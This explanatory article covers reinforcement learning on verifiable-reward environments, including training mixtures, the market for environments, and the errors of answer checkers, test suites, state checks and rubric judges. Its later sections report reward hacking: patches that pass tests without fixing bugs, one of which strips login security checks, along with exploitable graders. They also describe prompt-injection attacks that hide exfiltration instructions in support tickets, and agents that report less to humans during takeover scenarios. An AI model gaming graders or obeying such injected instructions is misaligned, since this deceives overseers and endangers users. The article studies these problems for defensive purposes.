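# Reinforcement learning across many verifiable-reward environments, and the comparison with ecological niches

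## What is reinforcement learning on many verifiable environments?

Reinforcement learning on many verifiable environments is a stage in training large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots and coding assistants. A model first learns to predict text by training on a very large amount of writing. It then attempts tasks whose outcomes a machine can check, such as solving a maths problem with a known answer or fixing a program so that it passes a set of tests, and each attempt receives a score. A learning algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Laboratories include many kinds of task in one training run, so a single set of weights has to handle all of them.

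People usually describe this training as raising one number, the average reward over the whole mixture of tasks. A less common description, borrowed from ecology, is that each kind of task favours its own behaviour, as a pond and a meadow favour different plants, and the finished model is a collection of local adaptations. Judging between the two descriptions requires knowing what the training does at each step.

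### One maths problem and one bug

Researchers call the model being trained the *policy*, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible response. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's account of its reasoning model, includes this problem: for a > 1, find the sum of the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x. Given this prompt, the model writes out its working one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It draws each token at random according to the probabilities it assigns, so the same prompt can produce different attempts. Each complete attempt is a *rollout*, and DeepSeek collected sixteen per question.

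DeepSeek required the final answer in a fixed format, for instance inside a box, so that a program could find it and compare it with the reference answer, here (√(4a − 3) − 1)/2. A match scored 1 and a mismatch 0. Responses that kept their reasoning and answer inside the designated tags earned a separate format reward. A *grader* is whatever turns an attempt into a score. This one checks only the final answer, so a rollout that reaches the right expression through two cancelling errors still scores 1. DeepSeek left proofs out of the mixture because their correctness is hard to determine.

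Suppose the prompt is a bug report about a date library that crashes on 29 February. In *SWE-World* (2026), a paper on training coding agents, such a task consists of a repository (the project's files), a base commit (one saved state of those files), the problem statement, and a set of unit tests, which are small programs that each check one behaviour. The model opens files, runs commands, reads the output, edits the code and submits a patch. *FC-SWE* (2026) defines one attempt as starting from the repository's original state and ending once the grader has evaluated the patch. The reward is 1 if every required test passes and 0 otherwise, so a patch that fails one required test gets the same reward as a patch that fixes nothing.

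A prompt and its grader together make up a *task*. An *environment* includes the actions the model can take, the setting they affect, and the tasks and graders that go with it. The maths problem needs almost no environment, because the model only writes. Fixing the bug requires an operating system, a copy of the repository and the tools to change it. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at environment startups and AI laboratories for a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, warn that these terms are not standardised. Some people in the field use "environment" for a single container with one task, others for a whole collection. A cloned spreadsheet program may support hundreds of tasks, while a coding environment often holds just one.

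Environments share a pattern of exchange with the model. OpenEnv, a software standard for packaging environments, reduces this exchange to a few calls. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Training agents for real-world tasks with OpenEnv* (2026) explains them with the word game Wordle. A reset call starts the game. Each step call submits a five-letter guess and returns feedback on the letters, a numeric reward and a flag for whether the game has ended. A calendar-booking task uses the same calls with different actions and observations.

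A *verifiable reward* is a score from a check that a machine can run, such as comparing an answer or running tests. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), that score is the learning algorithm's only information about an attempt's quality. The same article describes a project that trained a model to paint with code. Rendering timeouts and unavailable scorers returned a zero, so a crashed server counted as a bad painting until the developer excluded the affected attempts.

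The next step is to update the model's weights. If four of the sixteen attempts at the date bug pass the tests, the average reward is 0.25, so each success is 0.75 above average and each failure is 0.25 below. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm that DeepSeek used, divides these differences by the spread of the group's scores, then changes the weights to make the tokens in successful attempts more probable and the tokens in failures less probable. Because each attempt gets a single score, the update also reinforces unhelpful steps in a successful attempt, such as reading irrelevant files before finding the bug.

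Each of DeepSeek's training steps covered 32 questions with 16 attempts each, or 512 rollouts, and the company ran 10,400 steps for R1-Zero, the version it trained by reinforcement learning alone. *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (2026) describes the same layout, 32 prompts by 16 attempts, for training on a simulated server full of tools. When a batch holds both maths and debugging, the updates from the two add up to a single change in the same weights. But to produce those updates, an attempt at the date bug is compared only with other attempts at the date bug.

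The policy learns nothing from a task when all sixteen attempts pass or all sixteen fail, because no attempt scores above the average. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a minimum pass rate (the probability that the current policy succeeds) of around 2–3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 rollouts. A developer might also discard a task once the policy solves it about 70% of the time, and bring in harder ones.

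### From o1 to office work

The method became widely known on 12 September 2024, when OpenAI announced its model o1 in *Learning to reason with LLMs*. On the 2024 AIME, a hard American school mathematics exam, o1 averaged 74% with a single attempt per problem, compared with 12% for the earlier GPT-4o. OpenAI credited large-scale reinforcement learning on the model's chain of thought, the working it writes before it answers, but did not name the tasks or graders it used.

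The name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" (RLVR) came two months later, in *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024). Until then, most reinforcement learning on language models had used scores from a reward model, a second network that learns to predict human preferences. *Tülu 3* replaced that network with a function that checked each answer and gave 10 points if it was correct and none otherwise. Others had already done this for maths alone, but *Tülu 3* combined maths with instruction-following tasks that a program can check, using about 30,000 prompts in all. The run was small, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes it as a precursor to reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1.

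DeepSeek published its training recipe in January 2025. Its R1-Zero model went straight from text prediction to reinforcement learning, with no supervised training in between, and its score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during reinforcement learning. In April, OpenAI's *Introducing o3 and o4 mini* reported that reinforcement learning had taught both models to use tools and to reason about when to use them. In December, Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and former member of OpenAI, called RLVR the "de facto new major stage" of training in a review of the year that Willison (2025) quotes. That month, *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) reported that NVIDIA had trained its earlier models on different tasks in separate stages but now trained on all of them simultaneously, including maths, competitive coding, search, chat and general tool use.

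Environments for office work came next. Barber and Denain found that enterprise workflows, such as filing an expense report or updating customer records, were a major area of growth. Results have been uneven. In *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026), the pass rate on a tool-use benchmark rose from 10% to 33% for human-resources tasks, from 7% to 22% for sales, and from 20% to 25% for customer support, though the confidence interval for the customer-support gain includes zero.

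### One objective or many niches

The single-number description has a formula behind it. In *MIMESIS* (2026), a paper on training a model to imitate human users across several environments, the objective is, in slightly simplified notation,

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{d \sim p(d)}\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\,[\,r_d(\tau)\,]$$

Here θ stands for the weights, d for an environment, p(d) for its share of training, τ for a rollout by the policy π in that environment, and r_d for that environment's reward. The formula gives the average reward from repeatedly picking an environment according to its share and letting the policy attempt a task there. *Entropy Pacing Policy Optimization for Multi-Task Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead adds up the expected rewards of the tasks without any shares, which is much the same as giving every task an equal share.

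Suppose maths receives 60% of the training and debugging 40%, with pass rates of 50% and 20%. Then J is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.38. If an update raises the maths pass rate to 60% and lowers the debugging pass rate to 10%, J rises to 0.40, even though the model is now half as good at fixing bugs. On this view, nothing has gone wrong, because the developers chose the shares and should have given debugging a larger one if they cared more about it.

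This description matches how engineers write the problem down, and it explains why they balance a mixture by adjusting shares. But it is little help in working out what kind of policy training will produce, because very different policies can have the same J.

In the ecological comparison, a *niche* is a set of living conditions in which particular traits succeed. A maths prompt with an answer checker rewards long written working and a tidy final line. A repository with tests rewards running the code and reading the error messages, and a cloned sales database rewards filling in the right field. On this view, each environment selects the behaviours that earn reward there from those the policy already sometimes produces. The policy ends up with many such adaptations in one set of weights, and the prompt determines which ones are used. GRPO lends this view some support because it compares attempts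 only with others at the same prompt, so selection happens task by task.

The closest published statement comes from Karpathy's post *The space of minds*, which lists the optimisation pressures on language models beside those on animals. He expects models to be "spiky/jagged", strong or weak depending on the details of the training tasks. He does not think this makes them like animals, because animals face many tasks where any failure can mean death, which pushes them towards general competence, whereas a language model does not die when it miscounts the letters in "strawberry". He also attributes to models an "innate urge to guess at the underlying environment/task to collect task rewards", a single disposition that operates in every environment and is in some tension with their jaggedness.

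Uneven gains, such as 23 points on human-resources tasks and 5 on support tasks, are consistent with adaptation to separate niches but do not establish it. Training to raise a single average can also produce uneven gains, because some tasks are easier to learn than others.

### Four tests

Four questions do better at telling the descriptions apart.

Real training runs depart from the formula for J, which suggests that training always raises one function. Lambert and colleagues subtracted a penalty for straying too far from the starting model, so even their simple version did not maximise reward alone. In the second reinforcement-learning stage of *DeepSeek-R1*, rewards from a learned preference model entered only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, and a developer who discards mastered tasks changes the mixture as the run goes on. Such training may still be described as maximising one objective,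 but the description is less informative when the objective keeps changing. Improvement on one measure also may not carry over to another. Training raised the score of *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* on a tool-use benchmark from 48 to 56. Further training kept improving the share of each task's requirements that the model met, but the official score, which counts a task as passed only above a threshold of 0.75, stopped rising.

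Environments may also interfere with each other within the same weights, for example if practice at maths makes a model worse at debugging or slows its learning there. The niche comparison would then include competition for limited capacity. In practice, developers disagree about how serious this risk is. OdysSim, a predecessor of *MIMESIS*, trained a separate expert for each task and then trained one model on selected expert attempts, while *MIMESIS* trained one model on everything throughout. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) argues that a unified mixture helps prevent regressions on individual tasks. Its developers still trained software engineering in a separate stage, but they did so because those rollouts take far longer to generate, so the split isn't evidence of interference. There is a better hint of interference in some of Lambert and colleagues' small-model runs, which scored higher than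 the released model on school maths and instruction following but tended to do worse on other measures.

Another question is whether skill transfers to environments the model never trained on. A model that has learned a general ability to reason should do better there than one that has learned a collection of narrow adaptations. *RLVE* (2025) is well suited to testing this because it uses nested sets of 1, 4, 16 and 256 training environments, starting with multiplication alone, and holds out 50 more environments for testing. One founder of an environment company told Barber and Denain that maths tasks are easy to make but do not transfer as well to other capabilities.

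A model trained on many environments might learn hundreds of local habits, such as rerunning the tests after an edit or boxing the answer, each triggered by familiar surroundings. Or it might learn one general tendency to work out what will score well and do that, whatever the task. Karpathy describes this urge, and researchers call it *reward-seeking*. Both can produce identical behaviour in ordinary training, so it is hard to tell which one a model has learned. The two kinds of model behave differently in unfamiliar settings, especially where doing the job is not the way to get a high score. There, the reward-seeker goes for the score, while the model with habits does whatever the setting triggers.

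The answers to these four questions may differ. Training could optimize a fixed function and still produce a policy made of unrelated tricks, since the function describes the training procedure rather than the policy it produces. Conversely, a run whose mixture of environments keeps changing has no fixed function, but it might still leave the model with one very general habit of looking for the grader.

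## Which environments are models trained on, and who chooses them?

The formula for average reward assumes a fixed set of training environments and a fixed share p(d) of the mixture for each one. These choices define what is maximised if training is maximisation, or which niches exist if it is adaptation to niches. Either way, people determine much about the finished model before the first update. Some developers publish these choices, and others treat them as trade secrets.

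### What the published mixtures contain

DeepSeek trained R1 on 88,000 questions whose answers programs could check: 26,000 in maths (30%), 25,000 in coding (28%), 22,000 in science (25%) and 15,000 in logic (17%). The coding questions consisted of 17,000 competition programming problems and 8,000 bug fixes from real GitHub projects. Another 78,000 prompts covered ordinary requests such as creative writing, editing and role-play, including 12,000 meant to test whether the model's responses were harmless. Two learned reward models scored the responses to these prompts, because programs can't check work such as a short story.

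The need for answers that were easy to check also affected the format of the questions. Every science question was multiple choice, with four to eight options, and almost half were about chemistry. R1 was therefore trained to choose among given answers about chemistry, a much narrower task than planning a synthesis. A blind guess among four options is also right a quarter of the time.

Later mixtures include more of the tasks people do at work. NVIDIA trained the model in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) with a single RLVR stage that covered fifteen domains. Five involve using a computer: terminal use, software engineering, search, general tool-calling, and office and productivity work. Four are made up of self-contained problems: maths, code, STEM, and inductive and transductive reasoning (working out a pattern from examples, or applying the examples directly to a new case). Three involve handling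 text: answering questions about long documents, following instructions, and producing structured outputs such as JSON. The last three are chat, safety and general usability. NVIDIA doesn't list each domain's share of the mixture. It set the mixture with a method from an earlier Nemotron report and updated the tasks with recent collections before the run.

NVIDIA also varied the *harness*, the program that passes a model's commands to its tools and returns the results. It used many harnesses in the same run so that the model would not overfit to one. An experiment with groups of agents suggests that such overfitting is a real danger. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a 120-billion-parameter model on 147 environments, using a harness in which one copy of the model acts as chief executive and hires up to eight other copies, which coordinate through a message board.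 The trained model did better in this harness than as a single agent on 12 of 16 benchmarks, with an average gain of 3.6 points across all 16. The same harness lowered the scores of two models that had not trained in it, Nemotron 3 Super and Inkling Small, on 12 of the 16 benchmarks each. Nemotron 3 Super comes from the same base model as Avalon-M1, so the difference between those two comes from their later training. This is roughly what one would expect if part of what a policy learns is specific to the harness rather than the task.

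Developers with smaller budgets often use tasks that already exist. *Maco-RL* (2026) first trained Qwen3.5-27B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on publicly available software issues, terminal tasks from the TMax project, and tasks from the Claw-Anything collection. The second stage added more of all three "as they are developed". The mixture therefore changed partly because new tasks were ready, a reason unrelated to the state of the model.

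| Training run | What the mixture contains | Amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 (2024) | Maths; instructions that a program can check | About 30,000 prompts |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | Maths, coding, science, logic; general requests | 88,000 checkable questions (30%, 28%, 25% and 17%); 78,000 general prompts |
| *Nemotron 3 Ultra* | Computer work, self-contained problems, text handling, conduct with users | 15 domains in one stage |
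| *Maco-RL* | Software issues, terminal tasks, Claw-style tasks | 3 families, enlarged in a second stage |
| Zarov and colleagues | Tasks for groups of agents, including building software | 147 environments |

These amounts are hard to compare. DeepSeek counted questions, while Zarov and colleagues counted environments, each of which might hold one task or several hundred. A "domain" is larger still and has no fixed boundaries. The size of a pool also does not determine its share of training, because a run can sample from a small pool many times. In *Maco-RL*, for instance, the sampler took the model's performance into account for software and terminal tasks but drew Claw-style tasks uniformly. So even for the best-documented runs, the published numbers are only a rough guide to p(d), and readers cannot compute J for them.

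### What closed laboratories reveal

OpenAI did not disclose which tasks it used to train o1. Barber and Denain write that the tasks were maths and coding problems with verifiable answers, and that laboratories have since widened the range.

Most of what outsiders know about the rest comes from laboratories' job advertisements for people who build environments and their announced partnerships with software companies, such as Anthropic's with Benchling on biology workflows and OpenAI's with Shopify and Stripe on shopping. Barber and Denain think it likely that such partners often help create environments or tasks, though they do not know the details. This evidence shows roughly what closed laboratories want their models to do, but gives almost no idea of how much of a training run any one domain takes up.

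Barber and Denain's interviewees said laboratories build environments in-house partly for secrecy, and also to save the supplier's margin and use their own expertise in subjects such as AI research. Suppliers don't necessarily know how customers use their environments. One founder said it would be hard to tell how much they use an environment for reinforcement learning, and how much they use it to collect good attempts as examples for ordinary supervised training.

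The people who write the tasks can know even less. 科技迷M (2026), in *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"), describes a former journalist, called by the pseudonym Katya, who took work with the data company Mercor. She wrote questions that a user might ask a chatbot, an ideal answer to each, and detailed criteria for judging answers. Managers referred to the customer only as "the client" and did not explain the purpose of the project, which they paused two days after she started and then cancelled. OpenAI and Anthropic have both been customers of Mercor, but nothing connects either of them to this project.

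### The market for environments

Many start-ups only supply environments. Older data companies such as Mercor, Surge, Handshake and Turing, which used to sell mainly human-labelled data, now sell environments too. One founder says these companies mainly provide people, and can staff a large project faster than a laboratory could hire for it. Software companies are natural partners because they know the quirks of their own products best. Some don't want to take part, though. Amazon blocks most AI agents from its site and has sued the AI company Perplexity over a shopping agent.

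Barber and Denain's interviewees agreed that a task costs roughly $200 to $2,000. Especially complex software engineering tasks can cost $20,000, but rarely do. The simulated software that a task runs in is a separate cost. The research firm SemiAnalysis reported about $20,000 for a replica of a website, while one interviewee put a high-quality copy of a product like Slack at around $300,000. If 300 tasks share that copy, it adds $1,000 to the cost of each. Contracts are often worth six or seven figures a quarter.

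Training on a task can cost more than buying it. Mechanize, a company that builds environments, estimates that a laboratory spends about $2,400 on computing for each task during reinforcement learning. A laboratory that saved money by buying a $200 task with a broken grader would therefore waste about twelve times the purchase price on training.

The Information, a technology news site, reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year, the largest reported figure. At the prices above, $1 billion would buy between 500,000 and 5 million tasks if none of it went on simulated software, compared with R1's 88,000 checkable questions. The report covered only a discussion, not what Anthropic went on to spend. Even $1 billion would be modest beside the cost of computing. Projections put OpenAI's spending on computing for research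 and development at around $19 billion in 2026.

A supplier can sell the same environment to several laboratories or to just one. Two founders independently told Barber and Denain that an exclusive sale costs about four to five times as much. Suppliers have good reasons to prefer many buyers, since each additional sale costs them almost nothing and an environment loses value as models improve.

Some of those buyers are in China. The newsletter ChinaTalk estimates that American companies sell roughly half a billion dollars' worth of data to Chinese laboratories, including an unspecified share of environments, and it identified at least nine sellers. It reports that Mercor sold software-engineering environments to Alibaba, and cites reports by SemiAnalysis and Forbes that Surge sold environments to Tencent, Z.ai and Moonshot AI. AfterQuery, another American supplier, reportedly gets half of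 its $100 million in annual recurring revenue from Chinese customers, whereas Forbes put the Chinese share of Mercor's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 at 2%. These claims vary in quality, since some rest on sales data that ChinaTalk saw, some on other outlets' reporting, and some on one anonymous person at a Chinese laboratory.

ChinaTalk worries that Chinese laboratories can buy the same environments OpenAI or Anthropic bought, without paying to find out which ones are good. An exclusive contract does not fully prevent this, since a supplier that has learned to build a good copy of PowerPoint for one customer will make fewer mistakes when it builds a similar one for the next. ChinaTalk also worries that training on coding environments could make models better at finding security holes, and that biology environments could help with dangerous work such as designing bioweapons.

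A shared market for environments also matters for the ecological comparison. If rival laboratories train their models in copies of the same office software, the models face much the same conditions there and might acquire similar habits, despite their different weights and makers. This would be hard to demonstrate from outside, because laboratories also copy one another, for example by training on the output of a rival's model.

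### Valuable work that someone can check

One founder told Barber and Denain that laboratories look for "what's valuable and what is quantifiable". Most of the published choices fit that description. Fixing software bugs is valuable because programmers are expensive, and the fixes can often be scored with a project's existing tests. Maths is easy to check, but one interviewee thought demand for it might be shrinking. Office work has enormous commercial value but is harder to check, which helps to explain why it arrived later.

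The second criterion can change, because laboratories pay people to make more kinds of work checkable. A program can check whether code compiles, but not whether a financial analysis is sound or an advertisement is persuasive. 科技迷M reports that AI companies have responded by paying professionals billions of dollars in total to write strict, thorough criteria for doing a job well. A list of such criteria is called a *rubric*, and a model can use one to score attempts automatically. Mercor says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. So the range of environments depends on how much laboratories will pay to have each kind of work described, and they start with lucrative professions.

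Suppliers now simulate whole workplaces for the same reason. Turing's *AGI Advance* (2026) announced an environment for sales work that combines copies of commercial software, programs that verify the results, and a measure of difficulty based on three attempts per task. *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices* (Stanciuc, October 2026) reported that the start-up would use the money to build simulated jobs, and that its backers included Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman. The Atlantic has described more elaborate examples, according to a summary by the radio station WOWO. Turing invented a pillow manufacturer called Cirrus Sleep, with financial records, performance reviews, internal emails, disputes and office gossip. Another environment simulates a wrongful-death lawsuit against an assisted-living facility, with more than 100 fictional documents, including Medicaid records and a death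 certificate.

A simulated lawsuit with 100 documents is closer to legal practice than a multiple-choice question about law, but someone still has to decide in advance what a good result looks like. The rest of the simulation is background, and it can be odd. In one simulation, the staff of Cirrus Sleep suffer from burnout and rarely take time off. The Atlantic's report raises the worry that models could inherit unhealthy norms of this kind, but it offers no evidence that they do. Whether they could would depend partly on whether a colleague's burnout ever affects the score.

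Bugs in the environments themselves are a more ordinary problem. One lab researcher complained to Barber and Denain that many suppliers use AI to build faulty copies of websites that are useless for training. A model trained on such a copy could learn to work around faults that the real website does not have, and so adapt to the copy instead of the website.

Some buyers also want the tasks to overlap. A researcher at one of the newer laboratories said that tasks should draw on common skills rather than disparate ones. This complicates the comparison with separate niches, because developers who follow this advice choose environments that repeatedly reward the same behaviour. When a model trained on such a mixture does well on a wide range of tasks, its generality is partly a result of how people selected the training tasks.

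### Building for a model's failures

Developers also choose environments based on what their current model does badly. NVIDIA did this several times in its work on *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, mostly for the more than ten specialist models that it trained alongside the main model and then used as teachers.

A search agent fills its context window, the limited amount of text it can take into account at once, with long and partly irrelevant pages, and can run out of room before it finds the answer. NVIDIA had trained its previous model, Nemotron 3 Super, on search without teaching it to manage this, so for the new search specialist it added examples in which the model discards or summarises earlier results once they exceed its limit. In customer-service-style conversations the model stopped too soon, so NVIDIA added tasks in which each action depends on the one before. For terminal work it picked tasks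 that can take up to an hour, and it measured their difficulty again whenever the model's accuracy stopped rising.

NVIDIA went further in its training against *prompt injection*, an attack in which somebody hides an instruction in material that a model reads while doing a job for someone else. Each task begins with a harmless request, such as reading a support ticket, and the ticket contains a hidden instruction to do something sensitive, such as sending data out of the company. One model wrote the hidden instruction and revised it until a second model, which was trying to do the job, obeyed it. NVIDIA kept only the attacks that worked, so a model has already failed every task in the set.

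The same design made the tasks easy to check. The hidden instruction always requires a different tool from the one the user's request needs, so a program can detect whether the model obeyed it by looking at which tools the model called. Even safety problems seem easier to add to the training mixture when a program can score them.

Developers also look to benchmarks for weaknesses to fix. NVIDIA, for example, wanted a model that specialized in the kind of office work measured by GDPval, a benchmark of professional assignments that include producing spreadsheets and reports. It selected similar tasks from AfterQuery, had a strong model attempt them several times, and used the attempts first as examples for light supervised training and then as material for a form of reinforcement learning. This is a reasonable way to teach office skills, but because the benchmark guided the choice of practice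 tasks, a higher GDPval score afterwards is weaker evidence of general competence at office work.

In ecological terms, developers who work this way notice where an organism is doing badly and build more of that habitat for it. This is more like breeding or teaching, since natural environments do not do it. The practice fits the single-objective view fairly well, because the developers are correcting an average that left out something they cared about. It also fits the niche view in one respect, because they usually add a new setting with its own kind of success and seldom increase the weight on an old one.

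A developer can only do this for failures that somebody measures. Zarov and colleagues tested how their organisations of agents behaved when something was wrong, for example when other agents were attempting a takeover or a cyberattack. No agent joined in either, and at every checkpoint at least 99% of the agents playing engineers refused to sign a doctored safety report. However, reporting the problem to a human declined persistently during training in the takeover and cyberattack scenarios, while in the whistleblowing scenario it fell and later recovered. They think the most likely reason is that none of the 147 environments rewarded telling anyone outside the organisation, although their experiments do not isolate that cause. They intend to try training that rewards such reporting.

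## What does each kind of grader reward?

Every grader leaves some things unrewarded. In the work of Zarov and colleagues, for example, reporting problems earned no reward. Graders also misjudge some of what they do check. A *wrong pass* gives credit to an attempt that failed at the task, and a *wrong fail* denies credit to one that succeeded. Five kinds of grader cover nearly all the tasks described so far, and their errors differ considerably.

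### Answer checkers

An answer checker, like the one for R1's maths problems, extracts the final answer, standardises the notation and compares the result with a reference. Some checkers compare text, while others allow a small numerical difference or use algebra software.

Checkers that compare a model's answer with a reference answer usually err by failing correct answers. One problem in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) asks for the probability that exactly four of seven islands have treasure, if each has it with probability 1/5. The reference answer was 448/15625. The model gave the same number as a decimal, 0.028672, but the checker expected a fraction and scored it 0. Across 500 maths problems, the checker failed 52 correct answers and passed no wrong ones.

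In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) measured wrong fails by rewriting reference answers in ways that cannot change their mathematical meaning, so every rejection must be an error and nobody has to judge the answers. Four widely used checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same rewritten answers. Two setups of a single software library disagreed about half the time. In one default setup, whitespace and punctuation caused 93% of the failures on answers it was supposed to handle.

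Checkers do even worse outside maths. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) reports that one popular checker recognised only 47% of the correct answers in a more varied set of questions. DeepSeek's multiple-choice science questions avoid much of this trouble. *TinyV* (2025) reports that, in a public collection of over 250,000 maths problems, the most common cause of correct answers being marked wrong was ordinary words in the answer or the reference. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of grader errors, reports that *TinyV* found 38.5% of 226,000 rejected responses to be correct.

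Answer checkers ignore the reasoning. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) measures the consequences in a task where a response must give a decision and cite reasons for it, and a program can compute the exact score for the whole response. A grader that looked only at the decision preferred the worse of two responses 50.4% of the time, which is no better than chance. The task gives a lot of weight to the reasons, so ignoring them may do less harm in other tasks.

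They also give 0 to both a wrong guess and an admission of ignorance, so a model with a 10% chance of being right does better on average by guessing. If the grader instead gives a reward of *a* for abstaining, guessing does better on average only when the chance of being right is above *a*. NVIDIA used a reward of this type for one of the specialist teachers in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* and kept adjusting it during training to balance accuracy against made-up answers, but did not publish the values. The teacher scored 87.0 on a test of avoiding false claims in science, compared with 46.3 for the model it started from. Its training also included instruction-following and chat tasks, which may explain part of the gain.

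### Test suites

Test suites usually give full credit to any patch that passes every required test. A wrong pass occurs when a patch passes these tests but behaves incorrectly on other inputs.

In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) had a model attack 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. The attacker saw the bug report, the tests and the beginning of the correct fix, and tried to write patches that passed the tests without solving the problem. Rajan then ran the successful patches beside the correct fix to see whether they behaved differently. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the attacker, 22.4% of tasks accepted a patch that did. With the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5, 57.8% did, averaged over three runs. The tests were the same, so the result depends on the attacker as much as on the tests. Different behaviour also isn't always wrong.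 Only 21.8% of tasks accepted a Sonnet 5.5 patch that differed from the correct fix on a case described in the bug report.

Attempts not designed as attacks are better evidence about ordinary training. Rajan examined 873 patches that had passed their tests and become training data for an open coding agent. Of these, 19.4% gave a different result from the correct fix on a case in the bug report, and a model reviewer judged 6.9% to be wrong fixes. One removed security checks from a login service, and another loaded only 400 of the 589 components it should have. The rate of wrong fixes in a second training set was 5.4%. No person labelled any of these cases, and reviews by different models put the first set's rate between 6.4% and 10.5%.

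Test suites also fail correct work, for example by requiring a detail that the bug report never mentioned. OpenAI audited 138 hard SWE-bench Verified problems and found that at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct solutions. Adding stricter tests can make this worse. When Rajan had a model write extra tests to block the bad patches, 61.9% of the new tests failed the correct fix.

Sometimes the fault is in the environment around the tests. Zarov and colleagues audited 114 environments before a training run and still made 305 fixes to the environments' code during it. One public collection lacked the programs that 982 of its tasks needed. Some collections revealed the names of hidden tests or left the correct solution where the model could find it. NVIDIA had to delete each project's later history and block attempts to download it again.

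Even a correct test suite does not check whether the code is readable, and it can miss security holes that the patch introduces. NVIDIA supplemented the test result when training its software-engineering teacher, because the final reward sometimes credited or blamed the wrong behaviour. It excluded unfinished attempts from the update and penalised badly formed tool calls at the tokens where they occurred.

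### Checks on a final state

Many office tasks end with a change to a file, database or calendar, and a script can inspect the result. If the task is to book a half-hour meeting with a colleague on Tuesday, the script checks the final calendar for an event with the right person, length and day. It might give a pass or fail, or the share of conditions met.

A script that checks only for a new calendar event would wrongly pass an agent that deleted another appointment to make room, and one that requires a particular time would wrongly fail an agent that booked a different but acceptable slot. A large simulation has many details that a script can fail to check. *The Training Grounds*, a blog post on environment design, mentions one with 164 database tables and 512 tools, where the effects of one task persist into later ones. Changes left over from an earlier attempt could then make a later one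 fail even if the agent did nothing wrong.

NVIDIA's prompt-injection grader is closely related, but it checks the agent's actions rather than their result. It counts an attack as resisted if the agent never calls the attacker's chosen tool with the attacker's chosen arguments. An agent that does nothing also passes, so this check alone can't teach a model to finish the user's job.

There is less evidence about graders for agents than about graders for maths or code. Gupta and Joshi found audits of these graders but no studies of how their errors affect training. In one audit of scripted graders for tool-using agents, exploit rates ranged from 0% to 22.3% across 13 leading models. Strengthening the environments cut the exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8% without lowering the rate of real success. Rajan cites another audit that found exploitable graders in 323 of 1,968 terminal tasks, or about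 16%. But Rajan's own attempts to fool the graders of 61 scientific terminal tasks all failed.

### Rubrics

When a rubric does the scoring, each criterion has a weight, and a second model, the judge, decides whether the response meets it. The score is

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

where w_j is the weight of criterion j, and c_j is 1 if the judge thinks the response meets it and 0 otherwise.

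*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes a medical question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65 kg patient with severe acidosis, a dangerous excess of acid in the blood, over the first four hours. Three of the seven grading criteria are recommending a safe dose of about 150 mEq (a unit for amounts of dissolved salts), with weight 5; showing the calculation behind the full dose of 780 mEq, with weight 3; and explaining that the patient's blood results indicate severe acidosis, with weight 2. Counting only these three, a response that meets the first and third scores (5 + 2)/10 = 0.7.

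A response that gives only the safe dose scores 0.5, and so does one that shows the calculation and explains the blood results but recommends a dangerous dose. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) identifies this as a general weakness of weighted sums, because a policy can make up for missing a critical criterion by meeting easier ones. One remedy is to group criteria and give credit for a group only when the response meets every criterion in it.

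Gunjal and colleagues had models write rubrics for about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions, guided by reference answers. They trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. They replaced the individual weights with fixed ones: 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a known pitfall. The response that scored 0.7 would have scored 0.65 under this scheme. In the most successful version, the judge read the whole rubric and gave a single rating from 1 to 10 instead of adding up weights.

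Compared with training on a judge's rating without a rubric, training with one produced relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. The HealthBench result is hard to interpret because GPT-4o-mini both awarded the training rewards and scored the benchmark, so some of the gain could come from learning to suit that judge. The smaller gain on GPQA-Diamond is more convincing because the test has fixed answers. In a separate comparison on HealthBench, models trained on rubrics written without reference answers scored 32.0%, compared with 35.9% for rubrics written with reference answers and 34.8% for human-written rubrics.

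Some of the same researchers later tested the judges. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) compared several judges' decisions on individual criteria with the majority decision of three stronger models. The percentages below are shares of all decisions.

| Judge | Medicine: wrong pass | Medicine: wrong fail | Science: wrong pass | Science: wrong fail |
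|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.4% | 3.0% | 4.1% | 2.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.8% | 3.2% | 5.5% | 2.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.3% | 6.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 37.1% | 1.0% | 31.0% | 1.5% |

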